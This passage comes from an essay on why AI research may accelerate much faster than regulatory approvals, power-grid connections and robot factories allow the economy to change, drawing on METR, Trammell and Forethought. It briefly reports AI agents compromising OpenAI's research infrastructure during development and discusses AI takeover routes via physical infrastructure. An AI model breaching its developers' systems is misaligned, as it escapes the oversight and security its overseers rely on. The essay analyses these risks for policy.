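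Slow approval does not directly limit capability takeoff, the speed at which AI itself improves. A laboratory generally does not need a regulator's permission to run an experiment on its own computers. Researchers learn the result within hours or weeks, and a failed experiment usually harms nobody.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. On a set of mostly software tasks, that length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for the 21 months the company waited for follow-up on one group of patients in its lung program, the task length would grow almost 60-fold.

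AI is also speeding up the research that improves it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

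The laboratories themselves report larger gains, but on narrower measures. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its October securities filing, the company gave a third-quarter figure of over 45 times. The paper included Anthropic's warning that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. If coding were half of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to twofold, so a large increase in code is compatible with METR's estimate.

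OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied a lot by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

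AI still often needs human help with long tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Models seem especially weak at judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from benchmarks, with the length measured in real work. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's.

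Laboratories can also stop their own work. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI could end that delay itself, whereas a typical AI medical device waits about five months for a decision that only the FDA can make.

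### How many AI researchers can work at once

Research has serial steps even without a regulator. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds them to the usual model of self-improving AI. In that model, better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Ideas get harder to find, but progress keeps accelerating if the number of researchers grows fast enough to outweigh this.

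Trammell objects that in the usual model, any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once, so useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the ceiling. Tools for dividing and coordinating the work, which he calls parallelization technology, can raise the ceiling.

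The table illustrates his three cases with invented numbers. Automated research has made algorithms 16 times as good, so the laboratory can run 16 times as many AI researchers, but further progress has become four times as hard. The pace of progress is the useful number of researchers divided by the difficulty. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

| How fast the ceiling rises | Researchers available | Useful at once | Difficulty | Pace of progress |
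|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the number of researchers | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| More slowly than that, but faster than the difficulty | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Only as fast as the difficulty | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the top row, the ceiling makes no difference, and progress accelerates as in the usual model. In the middle row, it still accelerates, but more slowly. In the bottom row, the pace stays constant. That pace may still be faster than it was before automation, because copies of an AI system can share code and notes without years of training, and this would raise the ceiling once.

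Computing itself accounts for part of the limit on how fast AI can progress. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. If every new model needed a three-month training run that built on the last model's results, a laboratory could produce at most four generations a year, however many researchers it had.

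The rest comes from coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they don't all try the same thing, and copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to find out when extra agents stop helping. METR reported seeing no bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence that the ceiling isn't yet low enough to matter much, but weaker evidence about a laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers. Trammell also points out that AI researchers can accelerate research by becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

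### Power and building permits

AI development depends on outside approval when a laboratory needs more electricity. A new data centre requires a building permit and a grid connection, and the grid may need new power plants.

Grid connections can take longer than FDA reviews. US power plants completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from requesting a connection to selling electricity, up from less than two years for those completed in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024). These figures include the time developers spend on financing and construction, and they exclude projects that failed. Only about a fifth of the projects that requested a connection between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. Data centres wait in a different queue because they draw power instead of supplying it. In 2024 Dominion, the main electricity company in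 northern Virginia, warned that the largest new data centres there might wait up to seven years.

Much of this wait can be shortened. Engineers have to study how each project would affect the grid, and more engineers could do more studies. When one project withdraws, engineers may have to repeat the studies for others, so charging developers more for speculative requests can shorten the queue. Building a transmission line is harder to speed up, because it may need permission from several authorities and many landowners.

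A company in a hurry can generate its own power. The AI company xAI said it built its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and it used on-site gas turbines to supplement the grid. Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but not every permit. The county approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025, after months of complaints about air pollution and turbines running without permits. By then, manufacturers of large turbines also had a backlog of several years, though a company can pay more to move ahead.

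Suppose a data centre takes 18 months to build, its grid connection takes 60, and on-site turbines take 24. With turbines, the centre opens after 24 months instead of 60. A faster grid connection would then bring the opening forward only if it took less than 24 months. New reactors take much longer than turbines. TerraPower's, for example, is due to be completed about a decade after it was announced.

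Power shortages slow the growth of computing but don't stop research on existing computers. If a laboratory's computing capacity and the efficiency of its algorithms both double every year, it can do four times as much each year. If a grid delay froze its capacity for a year, it could still do twice as much, provided its algorithms kept improving at the same rate. They might not, because researchers need computing for experiments. The laboratory could also replace old chips with new ones that do more with the same electricity.

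### From research to factories

AI that has surpassed human researchers would still need machines to change the physical economy. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth driven by robots building more robots will start after the rapid improvement of AI itself and be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but building millions of robots would take years, even from a perfect design.

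Forethought describes three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, for instance through phones and cameras, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Finally, very small machines build things far faster than large ones. Forethought estimates, by comparison with rats and fruit flies, that such machines might eventually double in number within weeks or days.

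The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. To estimate how quickly fully automated factories could double it, Forethought first compares US factories' yearly output with the value of their buildings and machines. The output is worth about half as much, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to copy themselves. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

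A second estimate of the doubling time starts from a robot's cost and the value of its work. If a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, it pays for itself in five months. But a factory normally takes one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would require new factories within weeks. Forethought expects building that fast to be far more expensive, an extreme case of time compression diseconomies, so it estimates a doubling time of about a year.

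It also predicts that robots will get cheaper with experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. The total never reaches six years, however many doublings there are, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

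Suppose half of the first year is fixed time, such as waiting for a site permit that nobody can get until the previous factories are running. The doubling time then falls from 12 months to 9 and then to 7.5, but never below 6. After six years, the number of robots has risen about 128-fold. Fixed time prevents runaway growth but still allows the number to quadruple every year.

Even that limit applies only if each round of factories has to wait for its own permit. A government could approve a whole industrial zone in advance, or a company could apply for hundreds of sites at once. Forethought thinks the incentives to do so would be huge, because the country with the fastest-growing robot industry could gain a decisive military advantage. (Forethought's estimates are rough, and none of them includes approval times.)

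### When ability runs ahead of the economy

If research accelerates while approvals and factories take years, AI could be far more capable than economic statistics suggest. Many experts expect a long gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Question wording probably explains some of this 69-year difference, since different wordings of the same question moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

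Whether people think the gap makes them safer depends largely on where they think the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it. On that view, slow deployment limits the damage and gives institutions time to learn from small accidents before large ones become possible. According to Forethought's analysis, many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so people who fear a takeover also have a reason to welcome slow factory construction.

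But the agents that compromised OpenAI's research systems in July did so during development, before any regulator would have looked at a product. Mowshowitz points out that laboratories also keep stronger models than the ones they sell. If the danger comes from those models, slow approval of hospital software does not reduce it, and might make it worse by keeping the economy looking normal while the risk grows. Voters and officials who judge AI by its effect on jobs and prices would then prepare too late.

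Approval also slows some uses much more than others. A criminal can use AI to break into computers without approval, while a power company has to test new defensive software before connecting it to its control systems. Someone making a dangerous virus can likewise skip the trials that a vaccine designed with AI has to go through. In these cases a long approval process delays only the defence. Faster approval would help defenders more than attackers, provided it didn't let in faulty products that created new weaknesses.

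The gap might also close suddenly. Slow approval builds up a stock of finished products that people can't yet use, and an emergency or a change in the law could release many of them at once. Hospitals would then have to learn to use dozens of new tools in a few months, and would have much less chance to notice a fault in one before adopting the next. A steady flow of approvals would avoid this even if the average wait were the same.

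Governments can reduce the risk of being caught unprepared if they track AI's abilities directly. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, and adjusting policies for workers as effects on the labour market appear. If the gap between AI's abilities and the resulting economic growth is as long as approval times suggest, a government that waited for growth before doing either would act on safety years late.
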